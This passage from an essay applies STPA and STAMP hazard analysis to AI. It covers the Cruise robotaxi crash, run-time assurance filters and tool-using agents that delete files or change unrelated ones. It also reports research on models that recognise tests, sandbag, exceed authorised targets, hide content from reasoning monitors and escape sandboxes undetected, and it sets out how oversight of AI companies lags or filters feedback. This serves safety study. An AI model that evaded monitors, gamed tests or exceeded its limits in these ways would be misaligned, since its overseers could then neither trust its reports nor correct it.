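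*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticizes STPA-Sec for leaving out security problems that do not directly affect safety, such as the theft of confidential data. Such a theft can still help an attacker cause an unsafe command, since a stolen description of a power grid could reveal the matrix H. The available tools also leave much of the work to people. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that those for STPA and STPA-Sec generate causal scenarios only semi-automatically.

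Safety and security requirements can also conflict. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes research that combines STPA with a standard guide to security risks in order to find such conflicts automatically. For example, a password on a shutdown control makes it harder for an intruder to stop a plant but also delays an operator who has to stop it in an emergency.

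## AI systems as controllers

The Mars Polar Lander software stored its estimate of the landing state as a value that an engineer could find by reading the program. A neural network usually has no such value. Engineers often train one by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries commands, usually in a simulation, and a training program adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise a score. The result is a policy, a rule that turns observations into commands. Any process model it has is implicit in the parameters, so an analyst cannot read off which states it distinguishes.

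Using an AI system as a controller creates two problems. The AI may be unable to observe the state of the process, and people may be unable to observe the AI's estimate of that state. Suppose a network drives the rail vehicle towards its buffer. If its only sensor is a speedometer and its starting point is unknown, it cannot determine how much track is left, however much it is trained. Adding a camera may make the distance observable, but the engineers still do not know what the network has learned to respond to. It may brake at a signal that stood 200 metres before the buffer in every training run, and fail to brake on a line without such a signal.

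Engineers can test whether the network distinguishes two situations by presenting it with both and comparing its commands. If the commands consistently differ, it does. If they are the same, the network may still distinguish the situations, because one command can suit both. Engineers can test only a small share of the possible pairs.

### The Cruise accident

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

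The taxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where the pedestrian was crossing against her signal. She passed through the taxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her and threw her back into the taxi's path.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
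|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 miles per hour |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software begins sending braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 miles per hour |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
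| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

The software detected the collision but identified the wrong part of the car as the point of impact. It located impacts using the positions of objects it had tracked just beforehand with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The pedestrian was so low and close to the car that its body hid most of her from the lidar sensors. Only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, remained in view, so the software recorded a side impact.

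The taxi was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay in place after a frontal impact with a person, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify its position as a valid place to stop. The taxi dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The taxi lacked information about the pedestrian's position. It would have behaved the same way after the collision if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, because its rules treated anything that was not a vehicle as a person.

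The woman's position under the taxi was hidden from the lidar, but the software could have inferred it from other information on board. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, adds that the taxi had been tracking her for more than half a minute, and that its camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her. In his view, the taxi then behaved as if it had forgotten her. The wheels also slipped as her body resisted the car's motion. The resulting mismatch in wheel speeds finally stopped the taxi, although the software still had no record of a person underneath. Without that stop, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

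The taxi also had a safe default, which was to stay stopped until somebody had checked. But it moved off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, while remote staff needed up to five seconds to connect. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded Cruise cars blocking traffic may have encouraged this design. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

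The two analyses differ more over the first impact. Exponent thought a human driver probably could not have avoided it. Koopman stresses that a computer could have, because Exponent calculated that the taxi would have stopped in time if it had started braking when the pedestrian landed in its lane. He also warns that Cruise commissioned the investigation while trying to regain public trust, and recommends assuming that its findings show the company in the best possible light.

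According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the same error could follow a collision with any pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. The company recalled 950 units of the software and developed an update that would have kept the taxi stationary. It did not explain whether the update could detect a person under the car or only made the car remain stationary more often. Cruise later ceased operations. *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, notes that none of Cruise's driving software remained in use on public roads. NHTSA had examined 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, only five of which involved a collision. Ordinary driving data therefore gave engineers few examples of what happens after a collision.

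Cruise's managers were also missing feedback. The 14-second video they had that night ended before the taxi pulled over, so it could not show whether the car had moved again after stopping. Staff drafted a statement for reporters saying that the taxi had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer who had examined data from the remote assistance centre told colleagues about the dragging. Later that day, Cruise staff who knew about it did not mention it to state and federal regulators. They relied on a fuller video to show it, but connection problems may have kept the regulators from seeing the video properly. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later.

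### Run-time assurance

Investigators could reconstruct the taxi's mistake because its software had recorded an explicit category, "side impact". When a network's commands cannot be traced to such a category, engineers can avoid relying on the network alone for safety. In run-time assurance, which Al-Eryani applied to a mobile phone network, a simpler, verified controller stands by to correct it:

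1. The network proposes a command.
2. A monitor receives the current state of the process, or an estimate of it.
3. The monitor calculates whether the command would keep the process in a set of states from which the simpler controller can still prevent harm.
4. If so, the command goes through unchanged.
5. If not, the simpler controller replaces or adjusts it.
6. The network regains control when the danger has passed.

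Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, describe a version that changes the network's command as little as possible. A function h(x) measures the safety margin in state x, and the process is safe while h(x) ≥ 0. If the network proposes u*, the filter chooses the command u that minimises ‖u* − u‖² while satisfying

h′ + α(h) ≥ 0.

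The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The margin can therefore shrink quickly when it is large, but not at all when it reaches zero.

For the rail vehicle, let d be the distance to the buffer in metres and v the speed in metres per second. If the brakes can slow the vehicle by 1 metre per second every second, it needs v²/2 metres to stop, so h = d − v²/2. The rate of change of this margin is h′ = −v − vu, where u is the acceleration. Choosing α(h) = h gives the rule u ≤ h/v − 1. At 14 metres per second, the filter sets these limits:

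| Distance to the buffer (metres) | Safety margin h (metres) | Highest acceleration allowed (metres per second squared) |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | 28 | 1 |
| 112 | 14 | 0 |
| 105 | 7 | −0.5 |
| 98 | 0 | −1 (full braking) |

The vehicle will still stop in time despite almost any error by the network, as long as the filter has the right distance and speed. But if the position sensor overstates the distance to the buffer by 50 metres, a vehicle approaching at 14 metres per second will hit the buffer at about 10 metres per second, while the monitor's calculations show a safe margin throughout.

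Run-time assurance therefore removes the need to know the network's internal estimate of the state, but the monitor still has to observe the state that matters for safety. Intervening when the readings are ambiguous helps only if the backup command is safe in every state consistent with those readings. The Cruise taxi pulled over after a collision, which was supposed to reduce the risk but caused further harm.

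Hobbs and colleagues applied STPA to a planned flight test in which a neural network would steer a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. The test would have three safeguards against errors by the network. A filter like the one described above would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside the permitted airspace. A separate monitor would hand control to a safety pilot if the wingman exceeded limits on quantities such as airspeed or angle of attack. The safety pilot could also take over at any time.

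The team identified six hazards, drew the control structure and examined the signals between its parts for unsafe control actions. They found that the design needed more signals, including ones to tell the crew what the network was doing and which controller was in command. They also added a check on any new airspace boundary entered during the flight, because the filter could not protect an aircraft that started too close to the boundary. If the filter failed, it had to warn the pilot, and control had to pass to the pilot automatically. The team did the analysis before the system was developed, so it produced requirements but no flight results.

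The control structure also shows how the protective layers could fail together, because the aircraft sends the same position reports to the network, the filter and the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues list GPS dropout and loss of sensing among the common causes of hazards, and require the wingman to check whether the lead's reported position is reasonable. A plausible but false position could still mislead both the network and the filter. The safety pilot receives the same reports but can also look out of the window, and the team limited the tests to daylight and clear weather. An unmanned version would lose the pilot's view as an independent source of feedback.

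### Testing a learned policy from outside

Run-time assurance also requires engineers to know which limits to enforce. To find hazards they have not anticipated, they can look for conditions in which the policy fails. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA for this purpose. Ordinary STPA breaks a system into controllers and commands, but a policy trained as a whole has no separate parts for navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing. The method therefore divides the mission into phases and tests the same policy in each one. Analysts list the unsafe actions for a phase, disturb the sensors, motors or surroundings, and look for conditions associated with failures. They then restrict where the system may operate, or change the training and repeat the tests.

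The researchers demonstrated the method on a simulated drone that delivered packages in a forest. It carried lidar, GPS and motion sensors, and had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. They trained the policy for 20 million steps and reported results for the obstacle avoidance phase, with 20 flights in each condition.

| Wind (metres per second) | Flights that passed a single tree successfully |
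|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90 per cent. The researchers concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second if the obstacles resembled those in training. Their results do not justify that conclusion, because one flight in 20 failed at that wind speed, and even in calm air the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the minimum separation. Twenty flights are also too few to establish a low failure rate. A drone that failed on 14 per cent of flights would have about a one in twenty chance of completing 20 in a row.

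The tests revealed a weakness but not its cause. The listed equipment includes no wind sensor, so the policy may have been unable to tell a gust from calm air until it had drifted. It may instead have had enough information but never learned to use it, or the motors may have been too weak. A wind sensor would help only in the first case, and more training would help mainly in the second. Retraining one copy of the policy with wind readings and another without them could have separated these explanations.

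Senczyszyn and colleagues added training in progressively stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but did not report the results. They acknowledge that their method finds correlations between conditions and failures, not the reasons for the network's decisions, and that it may miss rare cases. Testing phases separately can also miss problems that carry over from one phase to the next, such as arriving at a tree too fast.

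*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) extends STPA to controllers that keep changing their own behaviour after testing, such as a car that adjusts its brake settings while running. Diemert and Weber classify these changes by how much engineers can establish in advance. Some settings are safe in all conditions. Others are safe only in certain conditions, which the system has to check for before switching. A setting for dry roads, for example, is safe only if the car can reliably detect wet ones. If engineers cannot list the possible changes or prove them safe beforehand, the system has to assess each one while running. Diemert and Weber tried the method on three systems from the research literature.

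### Language-model agents that use tools

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses a tool, such as a file search or an email program, reads the result and decides what to do next. The tools carry out its control actions and supply most of its feedback. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), an agent that sees its surroundings only through text and tool results may have no explicit, checkable record of the state of those surroundings.

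*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses ideas from STPA to set limits on such agents. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send emails. A user's appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease conflicts with a work meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting, but its email to colleagues reveals the reason.

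The researchers begin with the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy and the other attendees value prompt notice, so both leaks and delays count as losses. To prevent these losses, the researchers require that emails leave out private information and that the agent tell attendees about every change. They then turn these requirements into rules that software can check. Event details count as private with respect to anyone not invited, and the agent must send each attendee one email directly after every update.

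Separate software would inspect each tool call before it takes effect, so the agent could not bypass the rules. The software could allow the call, block it, require another call, or ask the user to confirm. To apply the rules, it would need every tool to label its data as private or public and as trusted or untrusted, and to declare whether the tool can read or change things. A tool could also label data "unsure", and the software could then ask the user about it.

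Doshi and colleagues tested this design only as a formal model. A program searched all sequences of steps up to a set limit. Without the rules, it quickly found leaks. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. They had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a real agent.

The guarantee depends on correct labels. If a tool marks a private event title as public, the enforcing software treats it as harmless and lets the email through. The published example also derives rules directly from harmful behaviour, without examining what the agent believed or what information its tools had failed to provide, although these questions are essential for some hazards.

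### An agent that deletes a file in use

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a company's shared drive. The agent can list files with their sizes and dates, search the user's project for mentions of a file, and delete files. It finds a large file of tax rates that nobody has changed for 14 months and that the project never mentions, so it deletes the file as unused. But a payroll program in another department reads that file every month, and the next payroll fails.

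| | Nobody uses the file | The payroll program uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Last change reported | 14 months ago | 14 months ago |
| Mentions found in the project | None | None |
| Result of deleting it | More space | Payroll fails |
| Result of keeping it | Less space | Payroll works |

The loss is that staff go unpaid, and the hazard is that a program lacks a file it needs. The unsafe control action is deleting a file while another program depends on it. To find the cause, the analyst looks for feedback that would distinguish the two columns and finds that no tool provides it. Even a more capable model could not work out from these results whether another program depends on the file, but it could recognise that they are inconclusive and keep the file or ask someone.

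Asking the user to approve the deletion helps only if the user knows about the payroll program. A message such as "Delete 212 unused files?" presents the agent's conclusion as fact. Doshi and colleagues also note that people who receive too many confirmation requests stop paying attention to them.

A better remedy is a tool that reports which programs have read each file. It should give different answers for "checked, and nothing uses this" and "not checked", because an agent could mistake an empty list for either. The analyst could then write this requirement:

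*The agent must not permanently delete a file unless a tool confirms that it has checked every system with access to the file, over a period long enough to include yearly tasks, and found no use.*

Moving files to a recoverable folder for 60 days would limit the damage. The monthly payroll would fail within that time, while somebody could still restore the table. But a program that runs once a year might not reveal the mistake until after the file had been permanently deleted.

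A run-time shield has the same limitation. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes a shield that represents the agent's situation as a set of recorded facts and lists the permitted actions for each combination, which always include handing control to a person. The same shield can be used with any agent because a file system responds to "delete" the same way whichever model sends the command. The method assumes, however, that the recorded facts and the chosen action contain everything in the agent's history that helps predict what happens next. The paper tests this assumption on logs and calculates a limit on the effect of violating it. But if the payroll failure appears only in another department's records, the agent's log will show a successful deletion.

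AI agents have damaged files in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 reported incidents and exploits and finds that 42 per cent involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. In 68 per cent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Collected reports cannot show how often agents cause such harm, and these figures do not distinguish agents that lacked information from those that ignored it.

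Controlled tests give a better idea of how often such failures occur. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5 per cent of file management cases, often while appearing to complete the task. The same models behaved very differently in different agent frameworks, so the tools and their interface matter as well as the model.

New feedback does not help if the agent keeps acting on old information. *StateWise* (2026) examined 100 coding sessions and found cases in which agents reused earlier records after new evidence showed that the records no longer applied. In the payroll example, an agent might keep a note that the tax table is unused even after a tool reports that payroll has started reading it. Such notes are easier to inspect than a network's parameters, and people can correct them, but they may not reveal goals or capabilities hidden in the model.

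## AI systems as the controlled process

An AI agent that controls files, cars or aircraft is itself a controlled process. Its developer decides when to release the model, what it may access and when to withdraw it, and the organisation that runs it makes similar decisions day to day. To decide well, both need to know what the model can do, which goals its training has produced and whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. A goal here is an outcome that the model's behaviour tends to bring about, and it need not involve anything like human desire. No instrument measures these things directly, so developers infer them mainly from what the model does and writes.

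The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability is similar to observability, but it is a matter of degree and has no equivalent of Kalman's rank test.

### Six mistaken beliefs about a model

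In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply STAMP to people controlling a system that contains an AI model. The controllers can change the model's standing instructions, replace the model, add filters around it or shut it down. The paper describes six ways the controllers' process model may be wrong. In each case, two states look alike in tests or routine monitoring.

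| Mistaken belief | Two states that look alike | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained the model towards the right goal | The training reward matches what the developer wants, or matches it only in the situations tested | Release the model into situations where the two differ |
| The model learned the goal it was trained on | It pursues that goal, or another one that leads to the same behaviour in tests | Trust it in unfamiliar situations |
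| Passing the tests proves that the model is safe | It behaves well everywhere, or only when it detects a test | Relax oversight after release |
| The model is weaker than it really is | It lacks an ability, or has the ability but did not show it | Use safeguards designed for a weaker model |
| The model is stronger than it really is | It can do the real job, or only the easier version in the tests | Rely on it for a job it cannot do |
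| Conditions have not changed | The model is working as tested, or has met new conditions that it handles badly | Keep running it under the old safety procedures |

Suppose a company trains a customer service model to settle complaints and rewards it whenever a customer closes a case. In tests, people close a case only when the model has solved their problem. Real customers may also close a case because they have given up, so the model may learn to wear them down. AI researchers call a badly chosen reward outer misalignment. In inner misalignment, the reward is right, but the model learns a different goal that also earned the reward during training.

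Better tests can help with most of these mistakes. For example, if the company recruited testers who give up easily, a model that wears people down would score differently from one that helps them. However, such tests are hard to think of in advance. Tests are much less useful against a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, or that deliberately performs below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Unlike a speedometer's reading, a model's behaviour may depend on whether it is being checked.

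The tank's operator could always stop the feed, and a developer may likewise have a command that is safe whether the model is weak or powerful. Strong safeguards protect people in both states, but they make the service slower or less useful.

But Barrett and colleagues describe how this option can disappear. As a company's income or an essential service comes to depend on a model, the people in charge may be unwilling to shut it down even when they recognise that they should. They may also relax safeguards after a period without accidents, although they cannot tell from the lack of accidents whether there was no danger or they were lucky.

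### Tests that a model recognises

A simple calculation shows how informative a test is when the model may recognise it. Suppose one model in ten has a harmful hidden goal. The test exposes this goal 80 per cent of the time if the model does not recognise the test, and never if it does. Models without the goal always pass.

| Chance that a model with the goal recognises the test | Chance that a model that passed has the goal |
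|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 9.3% |
| 100% | 10% |

In the last row, a pass gives the developer no information, and repeating the test would not help. The developer would need a test that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use, or evidence from ordinary use.

A recent result from OpenAI is hard to interpret for this reason. The company tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

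According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning contained far more mentions of being evaluated than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to the model, concluded that this limited the value of its tests. The score of zero could therefore come from a model that keeps to its limits or from one that recognised the test. The score is still some evidence of improvement, because the older model's failures show that the test can detect the behaviour, but it is weaker evidence than the same score from a model that could not recognise tests.

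### An agent that looks for bomb threats

Barrett and colleagues analyze a hypothetical agent that reads suspects' messages for an intelligence agency and flags planned bombings. Its human controllers check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations and compare the flags with what they learn from other sources.

Suppose the controllers tell the agent to flag certain words, and the samples show that it ignores some of them. It may have a conflicting goal, such as protecting people's privacy, in which case the controllers should correct it. Or it may have found patterns that predict attacks better than the chosen words do, in which case forcing it back to the word list would make the agency more likely to miss a bomb. Barrett and colleagues describe both possibilities. The samples could look the same in either case, but the right commands are opposite.

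The agency could tell the agent to flag conversations that meet either standard, but the false alarms might overwhelm the people who check them. Testing the agent on old cases with known outcomes before changing anything would be safer. If the agent's own patterns found more of the real plots than the word list did, the controllers would have a reason to keep those patterns.

The samples are also misleading if the agent behaves better in conversations that it expects people to check. Information from other sources is valuable because it does not pass through the agent. However, it may reveal a missed threat too late, and its absence does not prove that the agent caught every threat.

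### An AI company as a control structure

Barrett and colleagues leave managers and regulators largely out of their analysis. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines a whole AI company whose engineers use a coding agent on the company's own software. The agent may be able to change the systems the company uses to train, test and monitor AI. The paper defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

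Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed this generic company from laws and from documents published by developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* had already applied STPA to an AI coding agent and found that the method could reveal causes that less structured methods may miss. Carlucci and colleagues combine STPA with two other methods.

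| Method | What it examines | Main result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Whether published plans describe complete control loops | About 50 gaps and inconsistencies | A gap in the public record may not exist inside a company |
| STPA | Which commands could be unsafe, and why | Eight hazards and 35 general types of loss scenario | Other analysts might draw a different control structure |
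| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Whether ordinary variations in people's work can combine to weaken safeguards | Four patterns of gradual or sudden weakening | It assumes that nobody is working against the safeguards |

The published documents describe access controls, monitoring and code review in detail, but contain much less about who is in charge of them. Four control actions have no named controller: maintaining the policy on what the model may access, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents to the regulator. The documents name an executive who can authorise temporary use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with matching authority to cut back its use.

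Carlucci and colleagues found no feedback channel in five of the 21 control relationships they list. Two of the five are the executive's decisions about scaling up AI development and about using a model before its audit. They acknowledge that a company may have named people and good information for all these decisions without disclosing it, so the gaps show what outsiders cannot check. The most striking gap is the lack of a named person for risk assessment, because Californian law requires developers to do that work.

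### Feedback that arrives late or filtered

In the documents that give a figure, a person reviews suspicious activity about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. Agents may work on a single task for hours or a whole day. If a person reviews an eight-hour session 30 minutes after it ends, a harmful change made in the first hour will go unseen for at least seven and a half hours, and other software may depend on it by then.

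An order to stop the agent would then be an unsafe control action because it came too late. The cause could be late feedback, or a slow approval procedure after the safety team had understood the danger. Carlucci and colleagues would require the company to detect and stop harmful actions faster than the agent can complete them. If the company cannot, it should slow the agent down or hold back its output. Holding back all output would remove much of the benefit of a fast agent, so a company might delay only changes that are hard to reverse.

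People also see only a small part of what agents do. Automated monitors filter the sessions first, and under one company's published arrangement, people are left with about thirty summaries a week to read. When the monitors pass nothing on, people can't tell whether nothing was wrong or the monitors missed a problem. The master of the Herald of Free Enterprise faced the same ambiguity when he heard nothing about the bow doors. Carlucci and colleagues consider it a hazard when automated software alone filters critical information before it reaches a person.

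Reading a random sample of unfiltered sessions would check the monitors, but slowly. Suppose one session in 1,000 contains a problem and the reader always recognises it. Someone reading thirty sessions a week would find at least one problem in about 3 per cent of weeks, and would have a 79 per cent chance of finding one within a year. This could show that the monitors were missing problems, but it would rarely stop a particular harmful action.

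### Safeguards that do not match the model

Carlucci and colleagues illustrate STPA with the hazard of a mismatch between a company's safeguards and the model's real capability or autonomy. They require the safeguards to be adequate for the model at all times. If a mismatch arises, the company must detect it and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

Detecting a mismatch requires a correct estimate of the model's capability. Barrett and colleagues warn that tests may underestimate it, in which case a mismatch could go undetected. A company that does not trust its measurements could give each new model the safeguards it would use for a more capable one, as a safety margin.

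A mismatch can appear overnight if the company installs a new model while its monitors are still set up for the old one. It can also grow over months as staff grant exceptions to access rules, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review procedure while the amount of AI-written code increases. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards.

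The agent can also distort its own feedback without having a hidden goal. Reviewers often read its explanation before or alongside the code, so they tend to confirm the stated intent instead of judging the code independently. As the agent writes more of the company's software and tests, its habits become part of the standard for judging its later work. Carlucci and colleagues derived these patterns from published descriptions and had no operational data on how often they occur.

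Better feedback would not prevent every loss they describe. Nine of the 35 types of loss scenario involve inadequate feedback. Ten involve a controller who has adequate feedback but still acts wrongly, for example because stopping the agent would be costly or because somebody else seems responsible. The other 16 concern commands that do not reach the process or do not have the intended effect. These numbers do not show how common each problem is, and the team acknowledges that using a language model to draft and group the scenarios may have skewed the list.

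The paper recommends that regulators ask companies to report figures regularly, such as the delay between an alert and an intervention or the amount of AI-written code per reviewer. Companies would publish summaries and give the sensitive details only to an auditor. These figures could reveal a gradual weakening of oversight that would not show up in a description of the company's safety rules.

### What models write and what they do

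AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents. Behavioural tests are used mainly in audits. During use, a second AI model often monitors the system by checking its actions and its written reasoning, the step-by-step text that many models produce before they answer or act. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

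*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the main figures. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out its working. In another, researchers told models to leave a simulated sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning.

| Measurement | Earlier models | Recent model |
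|---|---|---|
| Time a strong competition student would need for the hardest problems that the model solved without written working | About 6 minutes at most | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to leave the weakest sandbox that succeeded without an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2) |

The sandbox figure of 45 per cent comes from AISI's test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. It excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64 per cent of all its runs. If the model refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of the runs there. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex actions. A newer model, whose developer AISI did not name, escaped undetected in 32 per cent of its attempts, so the rate has not risen with every new model.

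AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use, without explicit instructions. It did find that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

Written reasoning is good feedback when a model cannot do a task without it, because a harmful plan that takes many steps would then have to appear in the text. As models solve harder problems without writing anything down, they could form more kinds of plans that never appear there. A harmful plan in the text is still strong evidence, and a monitor can act on it at once. But the absence of one is weaker evidence than it used to be that the model has no such plan, because the model may not have needed to write it down.

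OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. It found that models of this class could evade monitors of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to, but it saw no evidence of reasoning concealed in ordinary-looking text. It also found GPT-6 Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. A model can thus behave better on average and still be harder to check, which matters most in cases where the average is misleading.

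### Readings from inside the network

According to OpenAI's system card for the model, these results make it important to develop ways of auditing models beyond reading their written reasoning. One possibility is interpretability, the study of the numbers inside a network as it runs. A developer can record all of these numbers but has no reliable way to calculate the model's goals and abilities from them.

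To find the internal pattern that accompanies deception, researchers need examples in which they know whether the model is deceiving. They can create examples by telling a model to deceive, but the pattern may differ when the deception results from a goal the model acquired in training. A detector that works on instructed deception may therefore miss deception that results from such a goal.

One advantage of internal readings is that the model does not write them for a reader, but developers can lose this advantage if they use the readings in training. If they keep adjusting a model until a deception detector stops raising alarms, they may have removed the deception or only changed the pattern in the model that the detector looks for. Training a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning carries the same risk.

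Barrett and colleagues thought these techniques were better suited to development than to operation. But a network produces the same kinds of numbers whenever it runs, so a developer can also look for known patterns in them during use. This would help with a model that behaves differently after release, if the detector still works in the new conditions.

Combining behavioural tests, written reasoning and internal readings should give a better estimate of a model's state than any one of them, as long as they do not all fail for the same reason. If researchers use them only in situations that the model recognises as tests, all three may make the model look safer than it is.

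### Whether STAMP suits advanced AI

Carlucci and colleagues drew a model's control structure and found that the public record names nobody with the authority to pause the model. Testing the model's behaviour would not have revealed this. The ability to find such gaps is the strongest practical argument for applying STAMP to AI, because a missing name or feedback channel is easy to add once noticed.

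In *Unsafe at any AUC*, whose title refers to a common measure of model performance, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for system safety. They argue that scores for fairness, robustness or alignment describe a component under assumed conditions, while safety also depends on the people, incentives and organisation around it. For example, a better test will not make anyone safer if a company's leaders release a model even after it fails.

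One recommendation is to borrow from how large internet companies keep their services running. Leaders agree in advance how much failure to accept, and once a service exceeds that limit, engineers can delay new features. Similarly, before it has a finished model and a launch date, an AI company could decide which test results would stop a release. Leaders might still overrule that decision, but they would have to do so openly.

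Kroll and colleagues also reject the view that AI is too new for established safety science to apply. The Volkswagen emissions case supports them. The company sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Regulators therefore had to deal with a machine that behaved differently under test well before anyone measured such behaviour in language models. But engineers had deliberately written the rule into the cars' software, where other engineers could find it.

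Kroll and colleagues object to discussing risk "from AI" because they think it draws attention away from the systems in which people use it, and they say that monitoring and interpretability push the job of controlling risk down to operators and users. This is a fair warning about a company that releases a doubtful model and leaves its customers to monitor it, but a less convincing reason to neglect the model's own properties. A company with clear responsibilities and a good safety culture will still make bad decisions if its model behaves differently in tests than in use and nobody has checked for this.

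The main objection to using STAMP for advanced AI is that the controlled process may have a model of its controller. Kalman's test assumes that the sensors measure the process in a fixed way. If an AI system can predict what people will do with a test result, the result may depend on that prediction as well as on the system's abilities and goals. Barrett and colleagues mention the possibility of "control inversion", in which the AI comes to control the people who are supposed to control it.

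Controlled processes of this kind are not entirely new to STAMP, which has always included people. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, notes that behaviour may change in anticipation of an audit, and recommends that audits not be punitive. If developers train an AI model on the results of the tests they use to judge it, they reward whatever makes it pass. A rough equivalent of Dobbe's advice is therefore to keep some tests out of training, which would at least remove that direct pressure.

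Barrett and colleagues compare an advanced AI to a company with thousands of employees, controlled by a chief executive who knows far less than the employees do together. They concede that AI may differ in speed and in how widely it could deceive. The comparison is also weak because employees have different interests and can report one another, while thousands of copies of one model may all share the same flaw.

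The framework may therefore work for today's systems but not for much more capable ones. Barrett and colleagues call this an open question and say that no evidence on it can exist yet. They add that their framework does not address alignment, the problem of giving a model the right goals. They argue that even if nobody could control a much more capable system, trying to draw its control structure might show designers that they should not build it.

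That reply assumes the diagram would reveal the problem, but an arrow labelled "test results" looks the same whether or not the model can influence the results. For every feedback channel, analysts would have to ask whether the model can detect that it is being observed and whether it can change the reading. If it can do both, they should treat the channel like a sensor whose readings an attacker may have falsified. Dobbe calls it naive to expect system safety methods to transfer straightforwardly to AI, because AI is so flexible that even a good process model is hard to formulate. He suggests that the methods may help most in deciding when not to use AI.

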